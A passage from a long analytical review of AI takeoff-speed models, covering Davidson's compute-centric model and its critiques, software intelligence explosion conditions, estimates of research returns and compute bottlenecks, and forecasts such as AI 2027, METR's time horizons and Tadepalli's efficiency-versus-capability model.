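The percentages depend on wages in 2020, so translation counts for little because machine translation, which AI does well, has made it cheap. The referee suggested repeating the analysis with wages from 2000 or 2010 to see whether the forecast changes. The problem is clearer with a starting date of 1700, when most people worked in farming. Davidson estimates that people have since automated more than 80% of that year's cognitive tasks, using methods that came nowhere near automating the rest. AI could likewise automate 20% of the tasks of 2020 decades before it approached 100%, and those decades might feel like ordinary progress.

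The economy also creates new tasks. If people moved into jobs that didn't exist in 2020 and that AI couldn't do, automating every task on the 2020 list would leave them employed. Davidson suggests raising the training requirement to cover the new tasks. But the number of new tasks depends on how long takeoff lasts, so the user would have to guess the model's result before running it.

The end point is as uncertain as the start. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra observes that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to mean a weaker form of AGI, so their path from AGI to superintelligence looks longer than it would under a stricter definition. Davidson's definition is strict because it leaves no cognitive tasks for people, but nobody can directly measure when AI meets it.

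The model also assumes, questionably, that the training requirements for the easiest tasks are spaced in proportion to the gap between the requirements for 20% and 100% of tasks. If someone raises the requirement for the hardest tasks and leaves the 20% requirement unchanged, the model lowers the requirements for the easiest tasks. The wake-up then comes earlier, even though the new information was only about the hardest tasks.

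### Whether compute is enough

Davidson's central simplification is that enough computation would produce AGI with 2020 algorithms, and that new ideas only reduce the amount needed. Trent Kannegieter's *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* argues that larger training runs won't fix poor data or a lack of common sense. AI-written text could fill the internet and degrade later systems' training data, and copyright cases could make other data unavailable. Progress might then pause until someone found a new method. Davidson replied that AI-generated data might turn out better than random internet text and that abstract reasoning might improve with scale, but he agreed that missing ideas could delay full automation significantly.

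The referee drew the opposite conclusion from the same simplification. A new technique might suddenly get much more out of existing systems, as happened when researchers prompted language models to reason step by step. Better designs can also help more in larger training runs. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, need less computation than an older design, the LSTM, and this saving grows by a factor of about 150 as training runs go from 10^24 to 10^36 operations. Davidson's model treats the saving as constant. The referee therefore thought that takeoff could easily come sooner and go faster than Davidson expected. But if compute really were what mattered, the referee thought the wider gap would make takeoff slower than Davidson expected.

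Both criticisms are reasonable, and they widen the range of possible takeoff durations more than they move its centre. They most weaken the conclusion from the model that takeoff can last more than ten years only if the training requirement is extremely high, because a shortage of data for the hardest tasks could make takeoff that slow even if the computation were affordable.

Kannegieter also thought that Davidson underestimated how much effort large research teams waste. The model's "parallelisation penalty" corresponds to λ in Jones's equation and defaults to 0.7, so doubling the research effort speeds up progress by 62%. Lowering the parameter to 0.1 reduces that gain to 7% and delays full automation from 2040 to 2045 with the best-guess inputs. Davidson answered that part of the human penalty comes from hiring less able researchers as a field grows, which wouldn't happen with copies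 of an AI. If large numbers of copies were so inefficient, developers could run fewer at higher speed.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* proposes a stricter limit, in which useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or methods for dividing, coordinating and combining their work. If those methods lag behind, adding AI researchers does not increase useful research effort. Epoch thinks the methods have usually kept up in the past, when the number of researchers grew much more slowly than the number of AI copies could.

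Kannegieter's objection to the economic side of the model matters less for the length of takeoff. He thought automation would raise world output by much less than Davidson assumed, which would leave less money for AI. Davidson conceded that his assumptions about output were unrealistic, but thought the share of output invested in AI matters more than total output. A few large investors who expect AGI can raise that share without waiting for the economy to grow.

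### Inputs that events have overtaken

The most outdated input is the speed of software progress. Davidson assumed that algorithmic efficiency had been doubling every 2.5 years, which he called conservative, although he knew of estimates of 10 and 16 months for image recognition. Chan and colleagues' example from 2026 starts from a doubling time of 4.5 months. If that figure measures the same thing, effective compute grows almost 12-fold a year without any further help from AI, instead of the 2.5-fold Davidson expected once the largest run had its full share of chips. In the hand-calculated run, this cuts takeoff from four years to about one and a half. The true effect is probably smaller, because AI already contributes to today's software progress, so the calculation counts some of its help twice.

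The investment boom, by contrast, lengthens takeoff. Davidson wrote when the world was investing tens of billions of dollars a year in AI, and he expected the surge in investment to start at about 6% automation, worth some $3 trillion a year. Investment has since risen far above that level, although AI revenue is nowhere near $3 trillion a year. Early investment brings AGI closer, but it may also bring the largest training runs to their maximum share of the world's chips before takeoff begins. The takeoff calculated by hand would then last four years instead of 3.2, because developers would cross the whole gap at the slower pace.

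Developers have also learned to get better results by letting models reason for longer after training. Davidson expected this to become important. He cited an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. He estimated that such methods could reduce the size of the training run needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000, and possibly more. That would bring AGI forward by about five years in his best-guess scenario.

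The training requirement of 10^36 operations is harder to check, but it conflicts with the belief that takeoff is imminent. At the rates Davidson expected after the wake-up, the largest training run would have grown from 3 × 10^24 operations in 2022 to between 10^26 and 10^28 operations of effective compute by the end of 2026. With the faster software progress, it could be around 10^29. His best guess for 20% automation was 10^32, at least a thousand times more. Anyone who thinks AI can already automate 20% of cognitive tasks, or soon will, would therefore have to lower that figure at least a thousandfold. If AGI still requires 10,000 times as much compute as 20% automation, it then needs no more than about 10^33. That is closer to the lower of Davidson's two cases, in which the median takeoff was 1.7 years and he gave a 40% chance of takeoff in less than a year.

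## When AI does all the research: software feedback with fixed hardware

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model follows AI until it can do every cognitive task. Other models start when AI can do all AI research, and estimate how quickly software then improves on a fixed stock of hardware. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because developers can use a better system for research almost at once, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. If progress keeps accelerating without new chips, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

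Holding hardware fixed removes a large part of present-day AI progress. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year. Better training algorithms contribute another factor of 3 a year, and improvements made after training, such as tool use, roughly another 3. Software would therefore have to improve about 1.7 times as fast just to make up for the missing growth in computing power.

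### Fizzle or explosion

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain the feedback loop with a toy model in which all progress consists of research papers. At first, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can run two researchers. The pace of later progress depends on how many papers each further doubling takes.

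| Doubling | AI researchers | Fizzle: papers needed | Fizzle: time | Explosion: papers needed | Explosion: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. Progress speeds up if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last, because the number of researchers has doubled in the meantime. In the explosive case, the infinite series of doublings would finish after eight months.

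Outside the toy model, the outcome depends on r, the returns to research effort. Eth and Davidson ignore duplicated work (λ = 1 in Jones's equation), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and the whole series would finish in under three months. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first ten months.

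A fizzle can therefore be fast for a while. Eth and Davidson think the leading AI systems were achieving roughly a 30-fold gain each year from software and hardware together. In a more extreme example, where the first doubling takes three days and r is 0.9, the first year brings about five years' worth of progress at the earlier rate, the second about one and a half, and the third about one.

In the toy model, better software increases the number of AI researchers but not their intelligence. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, and treats it as a lower bound because developers could also use the extra labour to make each system more intelligent.

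### How fast the loop starts

The one-month doubling is a guess, but Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the AI workforce behind it. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens (fragments of words) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a working day. The daily output is therefore equivalent to the work of 20 million human researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ.

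This estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert costs no more to run than current systems. Eth and Davidson point out that the first such systems may need to run for a very long time on each problem. Ten million of them might then do only as much work as a few thousand people, although the cost would soon fall.

Jones's equation gives an implausible speed for a workforce of this size. With Chan and colleagues' λ of 1.40, a thousand times as many researchers would make progress about 16,000 times as fast. Software that now doubles in efficiency every 4.5 months would double every 12 minutes, too quickly for most experiments to finish. Ho and Whitfill (2025) similarly argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, a celebrated AI researcher, could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because experiments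 take time and some discoveries have to come in sequence.

Eth and Davidson roughly estimate that full automation would cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two. When they include gains in capability, the estimate falls to one month. Chan and colleagues leave out this initial jump in speed and start from the present pace.

### The threshold at r = 1

In their worked example, λ − β is 0.39, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, efficiency has to double log₂(10) / 0.39 times, which is about 8.5. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine doublings and add up their lengths:

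4.5 months × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

The first five doublings take 14 of those months, and the last four take only three.

The next table varies λ so that r passes through 1, while keeping β at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months. Nine doublings improve efficiency 512-fold.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings | Pace afterwards compared with the start |
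|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 76% | 17 months | 11 times as fast |
| 1.05 | 97% | 35 months | 1.4 times as fast |
| 1 | 100% | 40 months | the same |
| 0.95 | 104% | 47 months | 0.7 times as fast |
| 0.7 | 123% | 9 years | 0.15 times as fast |

Crossing the threshold makes little difference at first. With r at 1.05, progress in the equation accelerates without limit, but its pace takes almost ten years to rise tenfold. By then efficiency would have improved by a factor of more than 10^19, and software would probably have reached its physical limits long before that. An explosion within a year or two requires an r well above 1 or a very fast initial pace.

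The starting speed matters about as much as r. If the first doubling takes one month instead of 4.5, every time in the table shrinks by the same factor, so 17 months becomes less than four. Even with r at 0.95, nine doublings take only about ten months, so a loop that gradually slows can finish them sooner than an accelerating one that started at the present pace.

Seventeen months is also short compared with the four years in Christiano's test. If growth were still near 3% when AI research became fully automated, and output kept up with software, there would be no time for a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling.

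### How many years of progress fit into one

The size of a software intelligence explosion depends on where it stops. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate the loop many times with different values for the initial speed-up, r and the distance to the limits of software. They conclude that software alone would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, with about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into one. Here, a year of progress means the recent annual progress from software and hardware combined.

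Chan and colleagues' example shows why the limit matters so much. Suppose progress follows their curve and then stops abruptly. The fastest twelve months are the last twelve, and they contain the following amounts of software progress, measured in years at the starting pace:

| Total improvement before software reaches its limit | Progress in the fastest year |
|---|---|
| 512-fold (9 doublings) | 2.9 years |
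| 1 million-fold (20 doublings) | 6.9 years |
| 1 trillion-fold (40 doublings) | 14 years |

The three cases differ by less than two months in total length. In reality, r would fall gradually as software neared its limits, so the last doublings would take longer.

Nobody has measured where the limits are. Davidson interviewed people about how far efficiency could improve beyond the human brain's, then had others review the guesses. In discussing the paper, he agreed that the uncertainty is "way bigger" than the simulation assumed, and that a wider range would put more probability on very large explosions. Based on this input alone, the 20% may be too low.

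### Estimating r from the records of human research

Economists estimate r from human research by comparing how many times software efficiency has doubled with how many times cumulative research effort has doubled. They usually measure efficiency by how little computation it takes to reach a given level of performance, and they use the number of papers or authors in a field as a proxy for effort.

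Eth and Davidson collected estimates for several fields, mostly from earlier work by Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last estimate is very rough. It divides a typical improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees. Image recognition is the most relevant field in the table, and its range of 0.8 to 2.4 is consistent with both a fizzle and an explosion.

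These figures leave out improvements made after training and most gains in capability, and including either might double r. Eth and Davidson therefore guessed that r was between 1 and 4. They then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers' computing power grew throughout the period covered by the historical data but would not grow if hardware were fixed. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30–60%, assuming that AI research is fully automated, hardware is fixed and people don't intervene.

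Ho and Whitfill later added language models and obtained central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 across three subfields. The estimate for language models was the highest, and its 90% interval, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning start below 1, at 0.73 and 0.38, though not necessarily in that order.

The paper counts behind these numbers miss research that one field borrows from another. Language models rely on "residual connections", for example, which came largely from work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill tried a different measure, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They used continuous growth rates of 1.3 a year for computing power, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for software efficiency. Computing power accounts for about two thirds of research spending, so they gave it two thirds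 of the weight:

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This is slightly below the threshold. It would rise if the measure included academic research, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly.

Full automation adds labour but not computing power for experiments. If labour supplies a third of research effort and computing power can partly substitute for labour, the relevant number is a third of r. That lowers the estimates from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, and the OpenAI figure to 0.3. On these assumptions, all the central estimates imply a fizzle.

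Chan and colleagues describe why estimates of r could be too high or too low. Transformers help most in large training runs, so some of the apparent software progress may have depended on growing hardware, which would make the historical r too high. But a better AI may be more useful than a larger number of mediocre ones, just as average researchers, however many, may be unable to replace one genius. In that case, an estimate that counts only efficiency would be too low.

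### Whether experiments need ever more computing power

Dividing r by three assumes a particular relation between researchers and computing power. The true relation is uncertain, and the uncertainty is large enough to change the answer. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express the relation as the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, more researchers can make up for scarce computing power, for instance by designing better experiments. If σ is below 1, research effort has an upper limit however many researchers there are.

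| σ | Condition for a software intelligence explosion |
|---|---|
| above 1 | r above 1 |
| exactly 1 | r times labour's share of research effort above 1 |
| below 1 | ideas get easier to find as software improves |

The last condition is implausible, because it would allow an explosion even with a constant staff of human researchers.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, which suggests that computing power and labor are good substitutes.

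They then considered what happens if useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, since researchers may learn little from a tiny model about a system thousands of times its size. This version counts the number of experiments a company can run near the frontier, each of which has become more expensive relative to wages. With the same data, they now estimate σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

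Neither number deserves much confidence. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct record of the compute used for experiments, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result.

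More efficient software doesn't remove the bottleneck by itself. It reduces the compute a given experiment needs, but if developers use the same gains to build more capable models, they also need more ambitious experiments. Eth and Davidson note that a researcher who could train GPT-3 on a laptop could run many such experiments, but the results might not be informative once the most advanced models were equivalent to GPT-12.

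The outcome then depends on how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from training runs that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. A fixed ability to extrapolate doesn't help in Whitfill and Wu's model, because it multiplies the number of useful experiments only once. AI researchers who kept getting better at extrapolating could keep increasing that number on the same hardware.

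On the other side, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to discover and validate. This supports the version with frontier experiments. But the evidence comes from discoveries made by people, who had little reason to economise on computing power while the supply was growing so quickly.

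A large temporary acceleration would also be possible with σ below 1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses the CES function from Davidson's earlier model, in which the scarcer input limits total research effort when ρ is negative. If labour and computing power have equal weight, unlimited labour raises research effort by at most a factor of 2^(−1/ρ).

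| ρ | σ | Largest possible speed-up from unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32-fold |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4-fold |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2-fold |
| −9 | 0.1 | 1.08-fold |

Suppose effort jumped immediately to the 32-fold ceiling, with λ and β both equal to 1. Software would improve 32-fold in about six months, instead of 22 months at the present pace. Progress would then slow to below the present pace as ideas got harder to find. This would be very disruptive, even though it counts as a fizzle under the strict definition.

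These ceilings also assume that research now uses a balanced mix of labour and computing power. One reader of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* imagined a world with the same computers but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than an ordinary researcher. Applying the same formula there would imply that billions of superintelligences could speed up Bob's work only by the same factor. The reader thought it would be an astonishing coincidence if the real world had that balance, given that computing power has grown much faster than the number of researchers. If labour is the scarcer input, the ceiling is higher than the table shows.

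Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to settle the matter. A company could give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare what they discover, or check whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Few organisations could afford to run such tests at the frontier.

### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, uses a method that doesn't depend on r. It divides the path to superintelligence into milestones, estimates how long human researchers would need to get from one to the next without AI, and shortens that time according to how much AI speeds up research. In the scenario, AI passes all the milestones within months of each other in 2027.

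The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt summarises the first part of the argument in a comment on Interconnects. Once AI can do all research engineering, humans working without AI help might need about five more years to build an AI that can do all of AI research. If AI makes progress five times as fast throughout, the work takes one year. It takes about six months if the speed-up rises steadily from 5-fold to 25-fold, and 15 months if the speed-up rises only from 2-fold to 10-fold.

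Milestones can include gains in intelligence that a count of AI researchers leaves out. But both inputs are judgements about systems that don't exist yet. Greenblatt, who thinks a rapid software explosion is likely, describes *AI 2027* as "quite aggressive" but plausible.

The forecasters have since changed their numbers. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers the arrival of AI and the speed of takeoff in a single model. It puts the full automation of coding three to five years later than their previous model did, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. According to *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026), Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, reversed part of that delay in the first update of 2026, moving his estimate for fully automated coding from early 2032 to mid-2030.

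METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model for having 33 parameters. One of them measures whether the length of tasks AI can do grows faster than exponentially, and changing it can move the forecast date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters and forecasts that AI will do 99% of AI research in about 2032.

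### How much research AI already does

Figures from inside the companies have begun to replace some of this guesswork. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the code Anthropic approved rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. But code is only part of research, and this share doesn't show how hard the rest of the code was to write. A broader measure, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed by itself with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

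The ratio of automated to other work thus grew about 35-fold in five months, or roughly doubled each month. If it kept doubling at that rate, AI would do 99% of the work by about April 2027, five years earlier than METR's model predicts. Two data points can't support that forecast. The easiest work probably moved to AI first, and part of the rise may reflect greater willingness to delegate rather than greater ability. But METR published its model in February 2026, before the increase, so its predicted date could well be too late.

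Researchers are also still needed for difficult problems. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automation are still too small to set off an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

### Erdil's slower forecast

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, co-founders of the automation company Mechanize, expected AGI in 2045 or later and did not find an intelligence explosion plausible, according to the description of a 2025 podcast, Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*.

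| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, extending a trend | AI completes research projects that take an expert several months | mid-2028 |
| Lifland | AI fully automates coding | mid-2030 |
| METR | AI does 99% of AI research | about 2032 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | AGI | 2045 or later |

Part of the gap between these dates arises because the forecasts are for different events, and AGI requires much more than automated coding. Erdil and Besiroglu's forecast is also the oldest of the four and predates the rise in automated research at Anthropic.

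In 2025, Erdil had doubts about the software loop, but he and Besiroglu still expected the economy to end up doubling every year or two, even without an intelligence explosion.

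## When AI does only part of the research

The condition that r exceeds 1 applies once AI does all AI research, but so far AI does only part of it. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) finds that AI's effect on a research field depends on what share of the tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks bottleneck progress.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies these ideas to the software feedback loop, to see whether it can run away while people still do some of the work. AI improves in two ways in this model:

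- **Capability** is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do.
- **Efficiency** is how much research a unit of computing power produces on those tasks.

Computing power here means the chips that run AI researchers. The number of these chips stays fixed, as does the number of human researchers. The distinction between efficiency and capability is unusual. An AI that writes better code at the same cost counts as more efficient, but it counts as more capable only when it can do a task that previously needed a person.

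Charles Jones's equation, which most takeoff models share, represents research effort as a single quantity. It therefore implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

### Why the slower improvement decides

Suppose AI can do 80% of research tasks and AI labour is unlimited. As in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, people concentrate on the remaining tasks, and total research can rise only to a ceiling of

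1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

times what people would produce alone. Here α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. The ceiling is 5-fold if σ is zero, so that plenty of one task can't make up for a shortage of another. It is 25-fold if σ is 0.5 and about 62-fold if σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's central value.

A real company has a limited amount of AI labour. The next table uses a σ of 0.5 and measures AI labour in multiples of the human research staff. Each entry shows total research relative to what the staff would produce alone.

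| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times the staff | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9.6 | 21.6 | 24.6 | 25 |
| 95% | 11 | 87 | 294 | 400 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 926 | 10,000 |

When AI does 80% of tasks, increasing AI labour from 10 to 1,000 times the staff raises research only about 2.6-fold. If AI labour stays at 10 times the staff, going from 80% to 99% of tasks raises research by only about 15%, because the same AI labour is spread over more tasks. Making both changes raises research 96-fold.

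### The two conditions for an explosion

Tadepalli keeps Jones's equation for the level of technology, A, and adds two assumptions. Efficiency is proportional to A^η, and the share of tasks that only people can do is A^(−μ). Larger values of η (eta) and μ (mu) mean that better technology brings faster gains in efficiency and capability. The model then has two measures of returns:

efficiency returns = λη / β

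capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

A software intelligence explosion happens only if efficiency returns and capability returns are both above 1. Efficiency returns are the number of times AI labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. They play the same role as r in models of full automation, but apply to the cost of running AI rather than training it. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling on research doubles for the same doubling of effort.

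The efficiency condition rules out an explosion in which AI learns to do more and more tasks but the AI workforce barely grows. With a fixed stock of chips, the same amount of AI labour would be spread over more work while new ideas became harder to find. The capability condition rules out an explosion in which AI labour becomes abundant but people can't keep up with their share of the work, which is again the Baumol effect.

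In the long run, acceleration depends only on the lower of the two returns, so capability returns of 10 can't make up for efficiency returns of 0.9. Although the human share of tasks never reaches zero in this model, progress can still accelerate without limit if that share shrinks fast enough.

### From task length to capability

There is no public list of all AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast capability grows. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task at which an AI should succeed half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. An AI with a 12-hour horizon therefore may not reliably complete every shorter task.

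The horizon doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, or every 131 days if the trend starts in 2023. These are the "four to seven months" that people often quote. Tadepalli uses the faster trend and converts it in four steps:

1. A doubling every 131 days is a continuous growth rate of 1.93 a year.
2. Better software accounts for about 46% of that growth, and larger training runs for the rest. Software alone therefore contributes about 0.89 a year.
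3. Above four hours, the share of working time that goes into tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k), with k equal to 1.31. Each doubling of the horizon then hands AI 60% of the work that people still do.
4. Multiplying 0.89 by 1.31 gives 1.16, the yearly rate at which software progress shrinks the human share.

At that rate, if people had to do 20% of the work today, they would have to do about 6% after a year and 2% after two.

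The third step assumes a Pareto distribution, in which every doubling of the horizon removes the same fraction of the remaining work. The result depends heavily on k. When Tadepalli fits the distribution to tasks longer than one hour instead of four, k falls to 0.52 and each doubling removes only 30% of the remaining work. Capability returns then fall from 3.45 to about 1.4. A study of open-source programmers gives a k of 1.87, but the programmers were asked for tasks of at most two hours, so the sample has few long tasks.

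The central value of k is based on only 15 tasks, and the longest measured one took people 18.5 hours. AI's time horizon was already close to that early this year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The effect of further gains in capability therefore depends on a part of the distribution that has not been measured.

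### How far the trend can be trusted

Cotra's experience shows that extrapolating the trend can underestimate the pace of progress. In January 2026, when the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours, she used the trend to forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The 12-hour estimate came within weeks, for a model released only two and a half months after the previous leader. She called her forecast much too conservative, although she did not take the exact figure literally.

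Part of the earlier growth may have been unusually easy. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. AI passed through the easy range after 2023, so the doublings behind the 131-day trend may have required less progress than the same number of further doublings would.

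The measured doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. METR (2026) reports a doubling time since 2023 of 165 days for its original suite and 131 days for the revised one. Even the revised suite had few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements again. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

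This is a problem for Tadepalli's conversion, which assumes that length alone determines whether AI can do a task. Suppose 5% of research requires judgement that AI never acquires. Capability returns would eventually fall to zero, and there would be no explosion by Tadepalli's definition. But with a σ of 0.5, research could still rise up to 400-fold before it reached the ceiling, so a group of tasks that AI can't do would not necessarily keep progress slow.

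### A near-even result

Capability returns come to 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff:

0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

Their 95% interval is 0.45 to 2.52. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates that disagree widely.

| What the estimate measures | Weight | Growth per year | Efficiency returns from this estimate alone |
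|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score, adjusted for cheaper hardware | 1/2 | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Computation needed to train language models to a fixed level | 1/6 | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Computation needed to train image-recognition models to a fixed level | 1/6 | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Improvements to language models that help equally at every scale | 1/6 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Tadepalli gives the first estimate the most weight because the model concerns the cost of running AI. But the last estimate, from a study that retrained old designs with and without particular innovations, may be the most relevant if hardware is fixed. The study accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, and all but a factor of 2.6 depended on increasing scale. If software progress still works this way, much of it would stop when training runs stopped growing.

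Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from plausible ranges.

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold (explosion) | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

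The 49% depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, so, as Tadepalli emphasises, it isn't a probability. It is also sensitive to small changes in the inputs. At the central estimates, lowering efficiency returns by about 6% would prevent an explosion. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, because it depends only on which of the two returns is lower.

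### What the model leaves out

The largest omission is computing power for training and experiments. Ho and Whitfill counted experiments as part of research effort, which lowers efficiency returns to 0.80, or to about 0.27 if only labour can grow. Tadepalli's near-even result therefore applies to the case where experiments don't slow AI researchers down.

The model also keeps η and μ constant, so better technology automates the last few tasks as readily, in proportion, as the first. An AI that becomes far better than any person at choosing research directions counts only as more efficient at that task. The model therefore leaves out the superhuman research judgement that drives faster progress in some other forecasts.

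METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some evidence about bottlenecks. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own research probably caused most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

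Tadepalli's model currently allows research to roughly double at most. If AI can do 26% of the work, the share Anthropic reported for August, even unlimited AI labour raises research only 2.2-fold when the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.61, and 1.35-fold when tasks can't substitute for one another at all. For research to double, either tasks must substitute for one another fairly well or AI must also speed up much of the work it can't yet do alone.

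Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the assessment as strong evidence that full automation is near, but only moderate evidence that an explosion will follow. Computing power for experiments hasn't grown faster than before, so a doubling of speed from extra labour counts against the strictest bottleneck theories. A shortage of experiments could still slow progress later. He concludes that it "still could go either way".

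### Adding hardware and the rest of the economy

Tadepalli holds the number of chips fixed. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) let research in each sector make research in other sectors more productive. For example, better software helps design chips, and better chips run more AI researchers. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

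Improving software and chips together can accelerate progress even when improving software alone would not. As a simplified case, suppose AI does all the research without duplicating any of it, and each doubling of cumulative effort doubles software efficiency 0.7 times. With software improvements alone, the AI workforce also doubles only 0.7 times, and progress slows. If the same doubling of effort also doubles chip performance 0.5 times, the workforce doubles 1.2 times and progress accelerates. This assumes that factories can put each new chip design into use at once, which in reality can take years.

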